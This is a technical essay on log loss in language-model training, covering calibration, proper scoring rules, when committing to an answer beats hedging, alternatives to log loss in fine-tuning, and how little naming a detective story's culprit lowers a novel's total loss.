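If writers got the four-way exercise wrong 20 per cent of the time, solving it would save only 0.67 nats, less than half of ln 4. If they got it wrong 75 per cent of the time, solving it would save nothing, because the printed digit would be equally likely to be any of the four.

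To save any of the remaining 0.253 nats, a model has to predict the slips themselves. Yudkowsky makes this point when he says that developers train GPTs to predict human errors, which is different from training them to make errors. Kulveit distinguishes systematic errors from random ones. A writer who miscounts the cycle of remainders by one place will always give the same wrong digit for a given exponent, and a model could learn to work out that digit. The table shows how many nats a model would save with each further thing it could predict about the slips, with the overall error rate held at 5 per cent.

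| What the model can work out | Expected loss in nats | Saving over an even hedge |
|---|---|---|
| The right digit and the error rate | 0.253 | 1.133 |
| Also which wrong digit a slip would produce | 0.199 | 1.188 |
| Also which fifth of the exercises contains all the slips | 0.112 | 1.274 |
| Exactly when the writer slips, and to which digit | 0 | 1.386 |

Identifying the wrong digit saves only 0.055 nats, because it helps only in the one exercise in twenty that contains a slip. Most of the 0.253 nats comes from not knowing when a slip will happen. If slips cluster in exercises with large exponents, a model can use the exponents to help predict them. If they depend on whether someone interrupted the writer, the doubt is informational again. Kulveit compares predicting such random errors to predicting lottery numbers, and thinks a model with limited resources would usually waste effort by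 trying.

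## What does a confident mistake cost, and when does it pay to commit?

A model that works through the cycle of remainders can miscount and arrive at 2 instead of 1. If it then puts nearly all its probability on 2 and the book prints 1, its loss is far larger than the 1.386 nats of an even hedge. Whether a model should commit, meaning put most of its probability on one candidate, therefore depends on how often it is right.

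Suppose the model gives its favourite among the four digits a probability c and splits the rest evenly over the other three. Its log loss is −ln c if the favourite is right and −ln((1 − c)/3) if any other digit is. At c = 0.99, a right answer saves the familiar 1.376 nats compared with hedging, but a wrong one costs 5.70, which is 4.317 more than the hedge. One mistake therefore cancels the savings from about three right answers. In general, committing beats hedging when the model's accuracy exceeds

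ln(3/(4(1 − c))) / ln(3c/(1 − c))

The table gives this break-even accuracy and the expected loss of a solver that is right 90 per cent of the time. Losses are in nats.

| Confidence c | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Break-even accuracy | Expected loss at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (even hedge) | 1.386 | 1.386 | – | 1.386 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 2.30 | 47.1% | 0.551 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 3.40 | 61.1% | 0.435 |
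| 0.99 | 0.010 | 5.70 | 75.8% | 0.579 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 8.01 | 82.7% | 0.802 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 100% | infinite |

This solver can easily beat an even hedge, which would do better only if the solver left less than about three millionths of its probability for the other three digits. Raising its confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 is much harder to justify. That change lowers the loss by 0.009 nats when the favourite is right and raises it by 2.303 nats when the favourite is wrong, so it lowers the average loss only for a solver that is right more than 99.6 per cent of the time.

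The break-even accuracy also falls as the number of candidates grows, because hedging over more candidates gives a higher log loss. At c = 0.99, it is 85.1 per cent with two candidates, 66.2 per cent with ten and exactly 50 per cent with a hundred.

At c = 1, a single mistake makes the loss infinite. Language models compute their probabilities with softmax, a function that gives every token a probability above zero, so in exact arithmetic their loss stays finite, though it can be very large.

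### Why the best confidence is the true one

In the last column of the table, the loss is lowest when the stated confidence equals the solver's accuracy. This holds for any accuracy. If a solver is right with probability r and states q, its expected loss is

L(q) = −r ln q − (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/3)

The slope of this function is (q − r)/(q(1 − q)), so the expected loss falls until q reaches r and rises afterwards.

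The same is true of a whole distribution. Let the outcomes have true probabilities p₁, p₂, … and let the forecast be q₁, q₂, …. The expected log loss of the forecast exceeds that of the true probabilities by Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ), the forward KL divergence. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1,

Σ pⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ) ≤ Σ pⱼ(qⱼ/pⱼ − 1) = Σ qⱼ − Σ pⱼ ≤ 0

where the sums run over the outcomes that can occur. The excess is minus the left-hand side, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast matches the true probabilities. That makes log loss strictly proper.

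In *Rational Decisions*, Good (1952) looked for a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately, and connected it with information theory. Gneiting and Raftery's technical report *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) traces the logarithmic score to that paper. It also proves that every proper score satisfying a mild regularity condition comes from a convex function of the forecast; for log loss, that function is negative entropy. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy (1956) gave the first general characterisation of proper scores for a finite number of outcomes.

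Expected log loss is lowest when the assigned probabilities match the true ones, so even a poor solver can save something. A solver that is right 60 per cent of the time and assigns 0.6 to its answer has an expected loss of 1.112 nats, which is 0.274 less than the even hedge. If it assigns 0.99 instead, its expected loss is 2.288 nats, which is 0.901 more than the even hedge, although its accuracy is the same. A solver that is right 30 per cent of the time and assigns 0.3 to its answer still saves 0.006 nats.

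A solver can reduce its loss further by stating lower confidence in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the 90 per cent solver has 99 per cent accuracy on four-fifths of the exercises and 54 per cent on the rest. If it states 0.99 on the first group and 0.54 on the second, its expected loss is 0.293 nats, compared with 0.435 if it always states 0.9. Both policies are calibrated, but the first is sharper, Gneiting and Raftery's term for forecasts that concentrate their probability more. They hold that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

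### Accuracy and the Brier score

Accuracy counts how often the candidate with the highest probability is right, regardless of how high that probability is. The 90 per cent solver therefore scores 90 per cent whether it gives its top candidate 0.26 or 0.999. Gneiting and Raftery call this the zero-one score and show that it is proper but not strictly proper, which means that a forecaster can't gain by misstating its probabilities but doesn't lose either, as long as its top candidate stays the same. Tied candidates share the credit, so an even hedge over four digits scores 25 per cent on average. By this measure, committing to one digit beats hedging when that digit is right more than a quarter of the time.

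The Brier score, which Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950, is strictly proper but bounded. Written as a loss, it is the sum over the candidates of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the right candidate and 0 for the others. The even hedge has a Brier loss of 0.75, and a certain but wrong forecast has the maximum loss of 2. The break-even accuracy is 62.0 per cent at c = 0.99 and rises only to 62.5 per cent at certainty.

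For the solver that is right 90 per cent of the time, the expected Brier loss is 0.187 at c = 0.9, 0.197 at 0.99 and 0.200 at certainty. The loss is still lowest at c = 0.9, but certainty adds only 0.013 to it, whereas under log loss certainty makes the expected loss infinite.

Scores with the same optimum can still differ in how well models train on them. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) compared three strictly proper scores, the logarithmic, Brier and spherical, for training translation and summarisation models from scratch. Models trained with the logarithmic score did best, and those trained with the Brier score converged slowest and performed worst. The training settings came from earlier work that used log loss, which may have favoured the logarithmic score.

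### Capping the loss with a hedge

A solver that tends to be overconfident can protect itself by mixing in an even hedge. The mixture gives weight 1 − d to the solver's prediction and weight d to an even hedge over the k candidates. If the solver gave the right answer a probability s, the mixture gives it

(1 − d)s + d/k

The mixture's probability for the right answer is at least d/k if that answer is among the candidates, so the loss can't exceed ln(k/d). The probability is always at least (1 − d)s, so mixing adds at most −ln(1 − d) to the solver's loss. With four candidates and d = 0.1, the loss is at most 3.69 nats, and mixing adds at most 0.105 nats.

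The next table takes a solver that is certain every time and right 90 per cent of the time.

| Weight d on the hedge | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 5.99 | 0.606 |
| 0.1 | 0.078 | 3.69 | 0.439 |
| 0.133 | 0.105 | 3.40 | 0.435 |
| 0.5 | 0.470 | 2.08 | 0.631 |

Expected loss is lowest at a weight of d = 2/15, or about 0.133, because the mixture then gives the favourite a probability of exactly 0.9. Any d from 0.05 to 0.3 gives an expected loss within 0.06 nats of that minimum, so a rough estimate of the solver's error rate is enough to keep most of the 0.951 nats it can save.

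A language model can output the mixed probabilities directly, without a separate mixing step. Training on log loss pushes it towards these probabilities when its confident answers are often wrong.

### Maximum likelihood and the direction of KL

Pretraining is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the parameters that give the training data the highest probability. Suppose that a solver's favourite is right in 90 of 100 exercises. If the solver states a confidence q every time, it gives the 100 printed digits a joint probability of

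q⁹⁰ × ((1 − q)/3)¹⁰

which is highest at q = 0.9. Minus the logarithm of this product is the total log loss, so maximising the likelihood and minimising the log loss are the same thing. Gneiting and Raftery describe maximum likelihood as one case of a general method, in which a statistician picks a strictly proper score and fits the model with the best average score on the data.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the standard loss as a cross-entropy against a target that gives probability 1 to the observed token and 0 to every other, so the loss on any single token is lowest when the model is certain of it. The best prediction becomes a frequency such as 0.9 only because the model has to make the same prediction in many similar contexts with different outcomes. Since the entropy of the text is fixed, maximising likelihood on a large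 sample amounts to minimising forward KL divergence.

The direction of the divergence matters most when people give more than one answer. Suppose a text reads "One prime factor of 35 is", and writers continue with 5 half the time and 7 the other half. The divergences, in nats, for a model that favours 5 are as follows.

| Model's probabilities for 5 and 7 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
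| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 2.761 | 0.685 |
| 1 and 0 | infinite | 0.693 |

Half the writers write 7, so the forward divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for 7 approaches zero. The reverse divergence depends mostly on 5, the model's usual answer. The model gives 5 at most twice the probability that writers do, so the reverse divergence levels off at ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

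If the model puts any probability on an answer that nobody gives, the reverse divergence is infinite, as it was for the even hedge in the reliable exercise book, but the forward divergence can be tiny. It is 0.01 nats for a model that gives 0.495 to each of the factors and 0.01 to the digit 6. Training on log loss therefore penalizes a model heavily for leaving out a common answer but only slightly for putting a little probability on nonsense.

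### When any correct answer will do

A model that gives 0.99 to 5 and 0.01 to 7 has a high loss on the text about 35, but it always answers the question correctly, because both are factors of 35. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) use cases like this to argue against log loss. They study supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pretraining in which a model trains on questions with good answers. A mathematics problem can have millions of valid solutions that differ in method or wording, and a user needs only one. They argue that the model should aim to be correct as often as the expert whose answers it trains on, and that it doesn't need to match the expert's distribution over correct answers.

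They also prove that maximum likelihood can fail at this aim. In their first example, one possible marking rule accepts only the answer 0, and the other accepts both 0 and 1. The stricter rule is the true one, and the expert always answers 0, which fits both rules. A model that answers 0 on every training question and 1 on every new question achieves the highest possible likelihood, but it gets nearly everything wrong if most test questions are new. A model that answers 0 everywhere has the same likelihood, so maximising likelihood doesn't favour either model, and a real network might well generalise correctly.

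The failure in their second theorem is harder to avoid, because the failing model is the only one with the highest likelihood. For example, suppose one marking rule accepts ten answers, A to J, while the true rule accepts A and ten answers outside that list. The expert always gives A, and we fit only models that spread their probability evenly over everything a rule accepts. The first rule's model gives A a probability of 1/10 and the true rule's model gives it 1/11, so maximum likelihood picks the first model however much data there is. That model is right only one time in ten. The failure depends on the restriction to even spreads, since no permitted model matches the expert. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood does well when the expert's behaviour belongs to a small known set of models.

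Their alternative keeps a weight for each possible marking rule and gives the answer whose accepting rules have the most total weight. When the expert's answer arrives, the method deletes every rule that rejects it, then doubles the weight of each remaining rule that would have rejected the method's own answer. The total weight never rises, while every mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so with N rules the method makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or ten for 1,024 rules. A simple majority vote among the surviving rules can make a number of mistakes proportional to N.

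Learning can be hard even when any correct answer is accepted. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study infinite collections of marking rules and give an example with three possible answers. Every rule but one accepts answer 1 for all questions, plus either 2 or 3 depending on the question. The remaining rule always accepts exactly 2 and 3. A learner that sees the full set of correct answers to one question knows which kind of rule applies, and can then give the same answer to every question. If the learner instead sees only one correct answer per question, from an expert who never happens to give answer 1, no amount of data is enough, because each demonstration shows that one answer is correct but not whether the others are.

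Hedging also regains some value when a system may give several answers and only one needs to be right. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, consider an imperfect expert who chooses between two answers and picks the right one with probability 1/2 + 2ε. A learner that must give a single answer needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations to find out which one the expert favours, while a learner that can give two answers returns both without estimating anything. More generally, they prove that allowing two or more answers reduces the worst-case number of demonstrations from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, that is a reduction from 10,000 to 100, before constant factors.

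The objection applies to models that answer questions, and much less to models that predict text. It also barely applies to the remainder exercise, which has one correct digit, so a model that matches the distribution of digits in a reliable book always answers correctly.

### Replacing log loss in fine-tuning

Several groups have tried fine-tuning with a loss of −p, where p is the probability given to the observed token. This loss is the negative of the linear score, which Gneiting and Raftery show is improper. In the four-digit case, any solver that is right more than a quarter of the time minimises its expected loss by stating a confidence of 1, including the solver that is right 90 per cent of the time. The same strategy is best for Kelly's gambler if he can't reinvest his winnings.

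For a system that has to answer questions, this bias can be useful. If the solver puts probability 0.9 on the answer it computes, an answer sampled from its probabilities is right 81.3 per cent of the time. If it puts probability 1 on that answer, the sampled answer is right 90 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning with −p can therefore raise the accuracy of sampled answers without making the model better at solving.

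*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) places the two losses in one family, (1 − p^α)/α, which approaches log loss as α goes to 0 and equals 1 − p at α = 1. For α between 0 and 1, expected loss is lowest when each outcome's stated probability is proportional to its true probability raised to the power 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.5, for example, the solver that is right 90 per cent of the time minimises its expected loss by giving its answer a probability of 0.996.

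Li and colleagues found that which loss works better depends on how much the model already knows. The table shows three of their comparisons, with scores in per cent. The puzzles are about words drawn in text characters.

| Task | Model | Average probability of training tokens before fine-tuning | Score with log loss | Score with −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of five benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
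| Medicine, average of ten benchmarks | LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Word-drawing puzzles, exact matches | Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0 |

In mathematics, log loss scored 38.2 per cent, about the same as −p, once Li and colleagues left out the tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. They conclude that when a model is already strong in a subject, the tokens it gives a low probability are mostly noise, and log loss puts too much weight on them.

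On the puzzles, the tokens the model has to learn are the ones it considers unlikely. If the model raises the probability of a correct token from 0.0001 to 0.01, log loss falls by 4.6 nats, while −p falls by less than 0.01. Training with −p therefore barely rewards early progress on an unfamiliar task.

Long reasoning also limits when −p helps. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on worked solutions of three kinds, averaging 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. Training with −p gave better results than log loss on the shortest solutions, but its results dropped steeply on the longest, while those with log loss kept improving. The longest solutions often double back, with words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Yu and colleagues suggest that models find many of these turns hard to predict and don't learn them under −p. After training on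 the longest solutions, two of the models averaged more than 20,000 tokens per answer with −p, compared with roughly 14,000 and 13,000 with log loss, which is consistent with the models failing to learn when to stop. The comparison is weaker because the shortest solutions came from a different source than the other two sets, and because Yu and colleagues didn't tune the training settings separately for each loss.

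Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) propose a change in the opposite direction in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They found that further fine-tuning with log loss can make a model overconfident, and so less likely to solve a mathematics problem in at least one of N sampled answers. This can happen even though log loss is a proper scoring rule, because that property concerns the expected loss on fresh text. On a training example the model has memorised, a probability of 1 gives the lowest loss, however unreliable the model is on new questions.

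Overconfidence makes repeated sampling less useful, because extra samples only help if they differ. When the model's top answer among four candidates is wrong, ten samples include the right answer 28.8 per cent of the time if the model gave its top answer a probability of 0.9, but only 3.3 per cent of the time if it gave 0.99. Chen and colleagues' modified loss limits the model's confidence, and in their experiments it restored the performance lost to longer training.

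## How large is the saving beside the loss of the whole text?

Finzi and colleagues borrowed their detective-story example from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. He gave it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) describes. They recorded the conversation in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the detective gathers everyone together on the last page and announces the culprit's name, which the model has to predict. Sutskever argued that a model's understanding of the text increases as it gets better at predicting such words.

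Suppose the novel has 130,000 tokens and a model's log loss averages 2 nats per token, for a total of 260,000 nats. Suppose also that there are ten suspects, that each name is a single token, and that the model gives all ten equal probability when it reaches the last page. Working out the culprit saves ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which is about nine millionths of the book's total loss. The average loss falls by 0.000018 nats per token, from 2 to 1.999982.

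Developers would not notice such a change. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Marin project published a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters before training it. Even a forecast that precise has only three decimal places, and a model would have to solve about 56 ten-way puzzles in every book to lower its average loss on a collection of such novels by 0.001 nats per token.

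### Measured losses per token

The 2 nats per token are an assumption, and checking it takes some care because model reports use different units. Some give perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss in nats, so its natural logarithm gives the loss back. Others give bits per byte, which divides the loss by the length of the text in bytes. From the definition in Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, the conversion is

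nats per token = bits per byte × bytes per token × 0.693

Wang and colleagues put a typical token at around 4 bytes. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence* used 0.71 bits per byte as a stand-in for the entropy of text, which comes to 1.97 nats per token at that length.

Three reports from 2026 give figures for particular models. *Agaram 2.5B* describes an open model built mainly for Tamil. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* gives perplexities on book passages for small models of three sizes. *Nothing from Something* covers a 124-million-parameter model, the size of GPT-2, trained on web text. The table's last column shows what the 2.30 nats would amount to if the model had the same average loss on the novel.

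| Model | Text | Reported figure | Nats per token | Saving, in millionths of the novel's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agaram 2.5B* | Held-out text, much of it Tamil | Loss 1.903 | 1.90 | 9.3 |
| Largest of the three sizes | Books | Perplexity 17.82 | 2.88 | 6.1 |
| Smallest of the three sizes | Books | Perplexity 33.58 | 3.51 | 5.0 |
| GPT-2-sized model | Web text, during training | Loss 2.99 | 2.99 | 5.9 |

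The closest match to 2 nats comes from the text least like an English novel, so the agreement is partly luck. The book figures come from the right kind of text, but the models are small, and a larger model would lose less per token. None of this changes the answer much, because a model that lost only 1 nat per token on the novel would still save just 18 millionths of the total by naming the culprit.

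The share of the total is also safer to compare than the saving per token, because tokenisers cut text differently. Wang and colleagues note that reversibly splitting a text into smaller pieces leaves its total entropy unchanged. If a model that reads single bytes had the same total loss on the novel, it would average 0.5 nats per byte over the novel's 520,000 bytes. Solving the crime would lower that average by 0.0000044 nats per byte, a quarter of the earlier figure, but would still save nine millionths of the total.

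Much of the remaining loss has little to do with the plot. Underwood (2024), in *can language models predict the next twist in a story*, points out that a model may fail to predict Jane Austen's next sentence because it is bad at Regency prose. To set style aside, he moves through a novel about 900 words at a time, asks a model what will happen next, and compares the forecast with the model's own summary of what does happen. Log loss, by contrast, includes style as well as plot, because it counts how well the model predicts every adjective as well as the murderer's name.

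### Shorter texts, and training on the answer alone

A saving's share of a text's total loss depends on the format of the text. A worked solution to a mathematics problem might have 500 tokens with an average loss of 0.4 nats, or 200 nats in total. If the model works out one answer in it instead of hedging evenly over ten candidates, it saves 2.30 nats, the same as in the novel, which is about 1.2 per cent of the solution's loss. If training scores only a one-token answer, the same saving is 100 per cent of the loss.

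| What the loss covers | Loss when hedging, in nats | Share saved by solving |
|---|---|---|
| A novel, 130,000 tokens at 2 nats | 260,000 | 0.0009% |
| A worked solution, 500 tokens at 1.7 nats | 850 | 0.27% |
| A worked solution, 500 tokens at 0.4 nats | 200 | 1.2% |
| A one-token answer | 2.30 | 100% |

A loss of 0.4 nats per token suits a model that already knows the style of the solutions well. Li and colleagues reported an average probability of 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which implies an average loss of at least 0.21 nats, so 0.4 is possible. The loss is higher on less familiar solutions. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic measured four open models on held-out mathematical reasoning and got between 0.619 bits per byte, for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and 0.710, for DeepSeek V4 Flash. At 4 bytes per token, these are 1.7 and 2.0 nats per token, as high as the figure assumed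 for the novel. Text full of digits and symbols may well have shorter tokens. At 3 bytes per token, the losses would be 1.3 and 1.5 nats, and the saving would be between 0.3 and 0.4 per cent of the total loss.

Researchers sometimes score only the answer when they test a model. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for models with 147 million parameters, whose accuracy on standard benchmarks was too close to chance to compare. It reports each model's bits per byte on the correct continuation, an average that leaves out the loss on the question. Developers can do the same in fine-tuning by leaving the prompt out of the loss.

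Even then, the share reaches 100 per cent only if the wording of the answer is certain. In the earlier example of "The remainder is equal to 1", a model that hedged over four remainders lost 3.69 nats on the last three words. Solving the problem saved 1.39 nats, or 38 per cent of that loss.

### Why a hedge costs only once

If a model hedges over k candidate answers and updates its probabilities correctly as the text continues, its extra loss over the whole text is at most ln k, compared with a predictor given the answer at the start. For a detective novel with ten suspects, that limit is 2.30 nats, even if the gardener's name appears another fifty times after the detective identifies him as the culprit.

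The proof takes a few lines. Let Pⱼ(x) be the probability that a predictor would give to the whole text x if it knew from the start that candidate j was the answer. A predictor that begins with an even hedge gives the text the average of these,

M(x) = (P₁(x) + … + P_k(x))/k

By Bayes' rule, once it has read the text, its probability that the true answer is a has become

w = Pₐ(x)/(k M(x))

Solving for M(x) and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

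−ln M(x) = −ln Pₐ(x) + ln k + ln w

The left side is the hedging predictor's log loss on the whole text. The first term on the right is the loss of the predictor that knew the answer. The extra loss is ln k + ln w. Since w is a probability, ln w is at most zero, so the extra loss is at most ln k. Neither the length of the text nor the number of times it repeats the answer appears in the formula.

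If the text ends by revealing the culprit, then w = 1 and the extra loss with ten suspects is the full 2.30 nats. Some texts never reveal the culprit, such as *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, which Dickens left unfinished. Suppose a reader starts with ten equally likely suspects and, by the last surviving page, gives the one Dickens had in mind a probability of 0.4. The reader's extra loss is ln 10 + ln 0.4, or 1.39 nats. With a final probability of 0.1, the extra loss would be zero, because that suspect's probability would have ended where it began. With 0.05, it would be −0.69 nats. A negative figure means that the surviving text fits a different culprit better, so knowing the planned ending made the text slightly harder to predict.

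The bound is a standard result about Bayesian mixtures. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives a short proof of a more general version, in which the starting probabilities need not be equal. The extra loss is at most −ln p, where p is the probability that the mixture first gave to the best predictor. If the reader first gave the culprit a probability of 0.01, the extra loss is at most 4.61 nats. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) proves the version with equal starting probabilities. It shows that the extra loss, which it calls regret, against any finite collection of predictors is at most the logarithm of their number. This holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses to make the regret as large as possible.

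Log loss is unusual in having this kind of limit. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) cites Vovk's result that regret, the extra loss from not knowing which predictor to trust, can stay constant no matter how many rounds there are only if the loss has a property called mixability. Log loss is mixable, but absolute error is not, so its worst-case regret keeps growing with the length of the sequence.

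### Clues and red herrings

The same algebra works for a single passage. If the probability on the true culprit is w before the passage and w′ after it, the extra loss on the passage is ln(w′/w). A hedging reader therefore incurs the extra loss on the passages where it learns about the culprit, and a novel with good clues spreads that loss over many pages. The following example has ten suspects, and the gardener is guilty.

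| Passage | Probability on the gardener afterwards | Extra loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.10 | – |
| Someone notices mud on the gardener's boots | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| The doctor turns out to have lied about his evening | 0.125 | −0.69 |
| The solicitor reads the will | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| The cook's alibi holds | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| The detective names the gardener | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Total | | 2.30 |

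The doctor's lie is a red herring, so it lowers the probability that the gardener did it. The extra loss there is negative because a reader who knew the gardener did it would have found the lie less likely than a reader who was still hedging. By the last page, only 0.22 nats of extra loss are left.

Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025) use a closely related framework in *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories with Language Models*. Their readers start by giving each suspect equal probability, and they measure a clue's effectiveness by how much they expect it to lower a reader's cross-entropy about the culprit. A brilliant reader's probability on the true culprit rises towards 1 before the revelation. A gullible reader interprets each clue naively, moves towards a distractor, and has to switch to the true culprit on the last page.

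A gullible reader can have a higher log loss on the culprit's name than someone who has not read the book. If red herrings have lowered the probability it gives the guilty gardener to 0.02, the loss on his name is 3.91 nats, and solving the mystery would have saved all of it. Wagner and colleagues call a reader strongly surprised if the story has left it worse informed than an even guess, and intelligent if it uses the clues almost as well as the brilliant detective. They prove that no single reader can be both when the stories follow the genre's conventions closely enough for a brilliant detective to solve them. At the opposite extreme, new evidence unconnected with any earlier clue, such as a security recording, settles the matter at the end of the story, and the doubt until then is informational.

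Even a perfect reader of the clues incurs the full 2.30 nats by the end, but a reader who fails to connect the clues with the culprit incurs them twice. Suppose that chapter two gives the shoe sizes of the ten suspects, all different, and that in chapter nine the police find a footprint of size 43. If the ten sizes were equally likely, every reader incurs a loss of ln 10 nats on this number, because nobody could have predicted it without already knowing the culprit. On the last page the detective names the gardener, who wears size 43. A reader who has compared the footprint with the list incurs no further loss on the name, while one who hasn't incurs another ln 10, so solving the crime reduces the total from 4.61 nats to 2.30.

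### When the same hedge costs more

The limit of ln k applies to a predictor that uses everything it has read. A model that could not connect the detective's announcement with the rest of the book might hedge over ten suspects at each of the fifty later mentions of the culprit. This would add 115 nats, which is still less than 0.05% of the novel's total loss.

Real models forget in this way when a text is longer than their context window. *Nothing from Something* trained its model on separate pieces of 1,024 tokens and discarded the remainder of each document. It would have split a novel of 130,000 tokens into 126 pieces and discarded the last 976 tokens, including the page with the culprit's name. *Agaram 2.5B* used sequences of 4,096 tokens and later 8,192, which is about a sixteenth of the novel. By the last page, most of the clues would be outside such a model's context window, so its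 uncertainty about the name is informational unless the detective goes over the evidence again. Sutskever's example therefore works as he intended only for a model that can take in the whole book.

The limit also applies separately to each independent decision. In a collection of twelve short mysteries with three suspects each, where solving one story doesn't help with the next, hedging adds 12 × ln 3, or 13.2 nats, to the loss. The general formula gives the same result, since there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible lists of culprits, and it takes the logarithm of that number. If the collection were as long as the novel, solving all twelve stories would save about 51 millionths of the collection's loss.

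The extra loss is smaller when decisions depend on each other. Suppose the author of the collection always makes the same suspect guilty, either the first, the second or the third to appear. A reader who knows this, but not which one, starts by giving each of the three habits equal probability and learns the right one from the first solution. The extra loss over all twelve stories is ln 3, or 1.1 nats, instead of 13.2.

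The saving's share of the total therefore depends on how densely independent decisions occur in a text. To make up 1 per cent of the novel's 260,000 nats, ten-way decisions would have to occur about once every 115 tokens, or some 1,130 times in the book. Few novels contain that many puzzles with ten plausible answers, but a page of arithmetic exercises can easily have more of them per token. How the loss is spread over the tokens of real text has to be measured.

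### Shown steps and hidden deliberation

Printing the working before an answer can move a model's loss from the answer to a token in the working without changing the total. Suppose a model has learned the cycle of remainders in the exercise on 7¹⁰⁰ but can't divide the exponent by 4. If the book prints only the answer, the model loses 1.39 nats on that digit. If the book first prints that 100 leaves a remainder of 0 on division by 4, the model loses the 1.39 nats on the 0 instead and can then read the answer off the cycle.

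Longer chains of steps can also change the total loss. A model that could find only the first and last digits of 3,847 × 6,219 lost 13.8 nats on the product, 23,924,493. A textbook might print the four partial products, 34,623, 38,470, 769,400 and 23,082,000, and then their sum. If the model can multiply by a single digit and add, it can predict each of these numbers from the preceding text and avoid nearly all of the 13.8-nat loss.

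For a model that can't multiply at all, showing the working increases the total loss. The multiplications by 9, 2 and 6 produce 14 digits that it can't predict. If it hedges evenly over the ten possible values of each digit, it loses 32.2 nats, compared with 18.4 for doing the same for all eight digits of the product. The words around the steps add more loss. A worked solution may therefore have a higher total loss than a bare answer, even when its final answer adds almost no loss.

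In the conversation with Huang, Sutskever said that asking a network to think out loud had proved extremely effective for reasoning. A network that thinks out loud generates its own steps before it answers. In ordinary pretraining, the model has to predict the next token immediately, so it has written steps to work from only where the text's author included them.

Courts produce both kinds of text. A jury deliberates in private, so a report of the trial may go straight from the closing speeches to "The jury found him" and the verdict. A model that thinks guilt and innocence equally likely loses 0.69 nats at the verdict. A judge sitting alone may give reasons first. If those reasons raise the model's probability of a conviction from 0.5 to 0.98, they account for 0.67 nats of the extra loss and the verdict for 0.02. Measuring the loss at the verdict alone would make the second case look easy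 to predict.

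## How much does reasoning lower the loss on real text?

The hedges so far have come from invented examples. On real text, researchers have measured models' uncertainty at each token and tested whether reasoning first improves their predictions. The results suggest that reasoning helps at a small minority of tokens. They are much less informative about how many nats it saves there, because they are mainly entropies and accuracies.

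### Where models are uncertain

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, problems from two years of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They collected over a million tokens of the model's responses, including the chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. The entropy of the model's prediction was below 0.01 at 50.64 per cent of the tokens and above 0.672 at 20 per cent.

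Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, found a similar pattern in 45.9 million tokens that three DeepSeek models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, generated on seven datasets. The 60 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked at the highest-entropy tokens in two large collections of worked mathematical solutions. The top 0.5 per cent had an entropy of at least about 1.55 in OpenR1-Math-220k and about 1.60 in Open-Math-Reasoning.

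The formulas in these papers use "log" without specifying a base, so the unit could be nats or bits. The next table converts each threshold into an effective number of candidates, which is the number of equally likely candidates that would have the same entropy.

| Entropy threshold | Tokens above it | Candidates, if in nats | Candidates, if in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.672 | 20% | 1.96 | 1.59 |
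| 1.55 | 0.5% | 4.71 | 2.93 |
| 1.60 | 0.5% | 4.95 | 3.03 |

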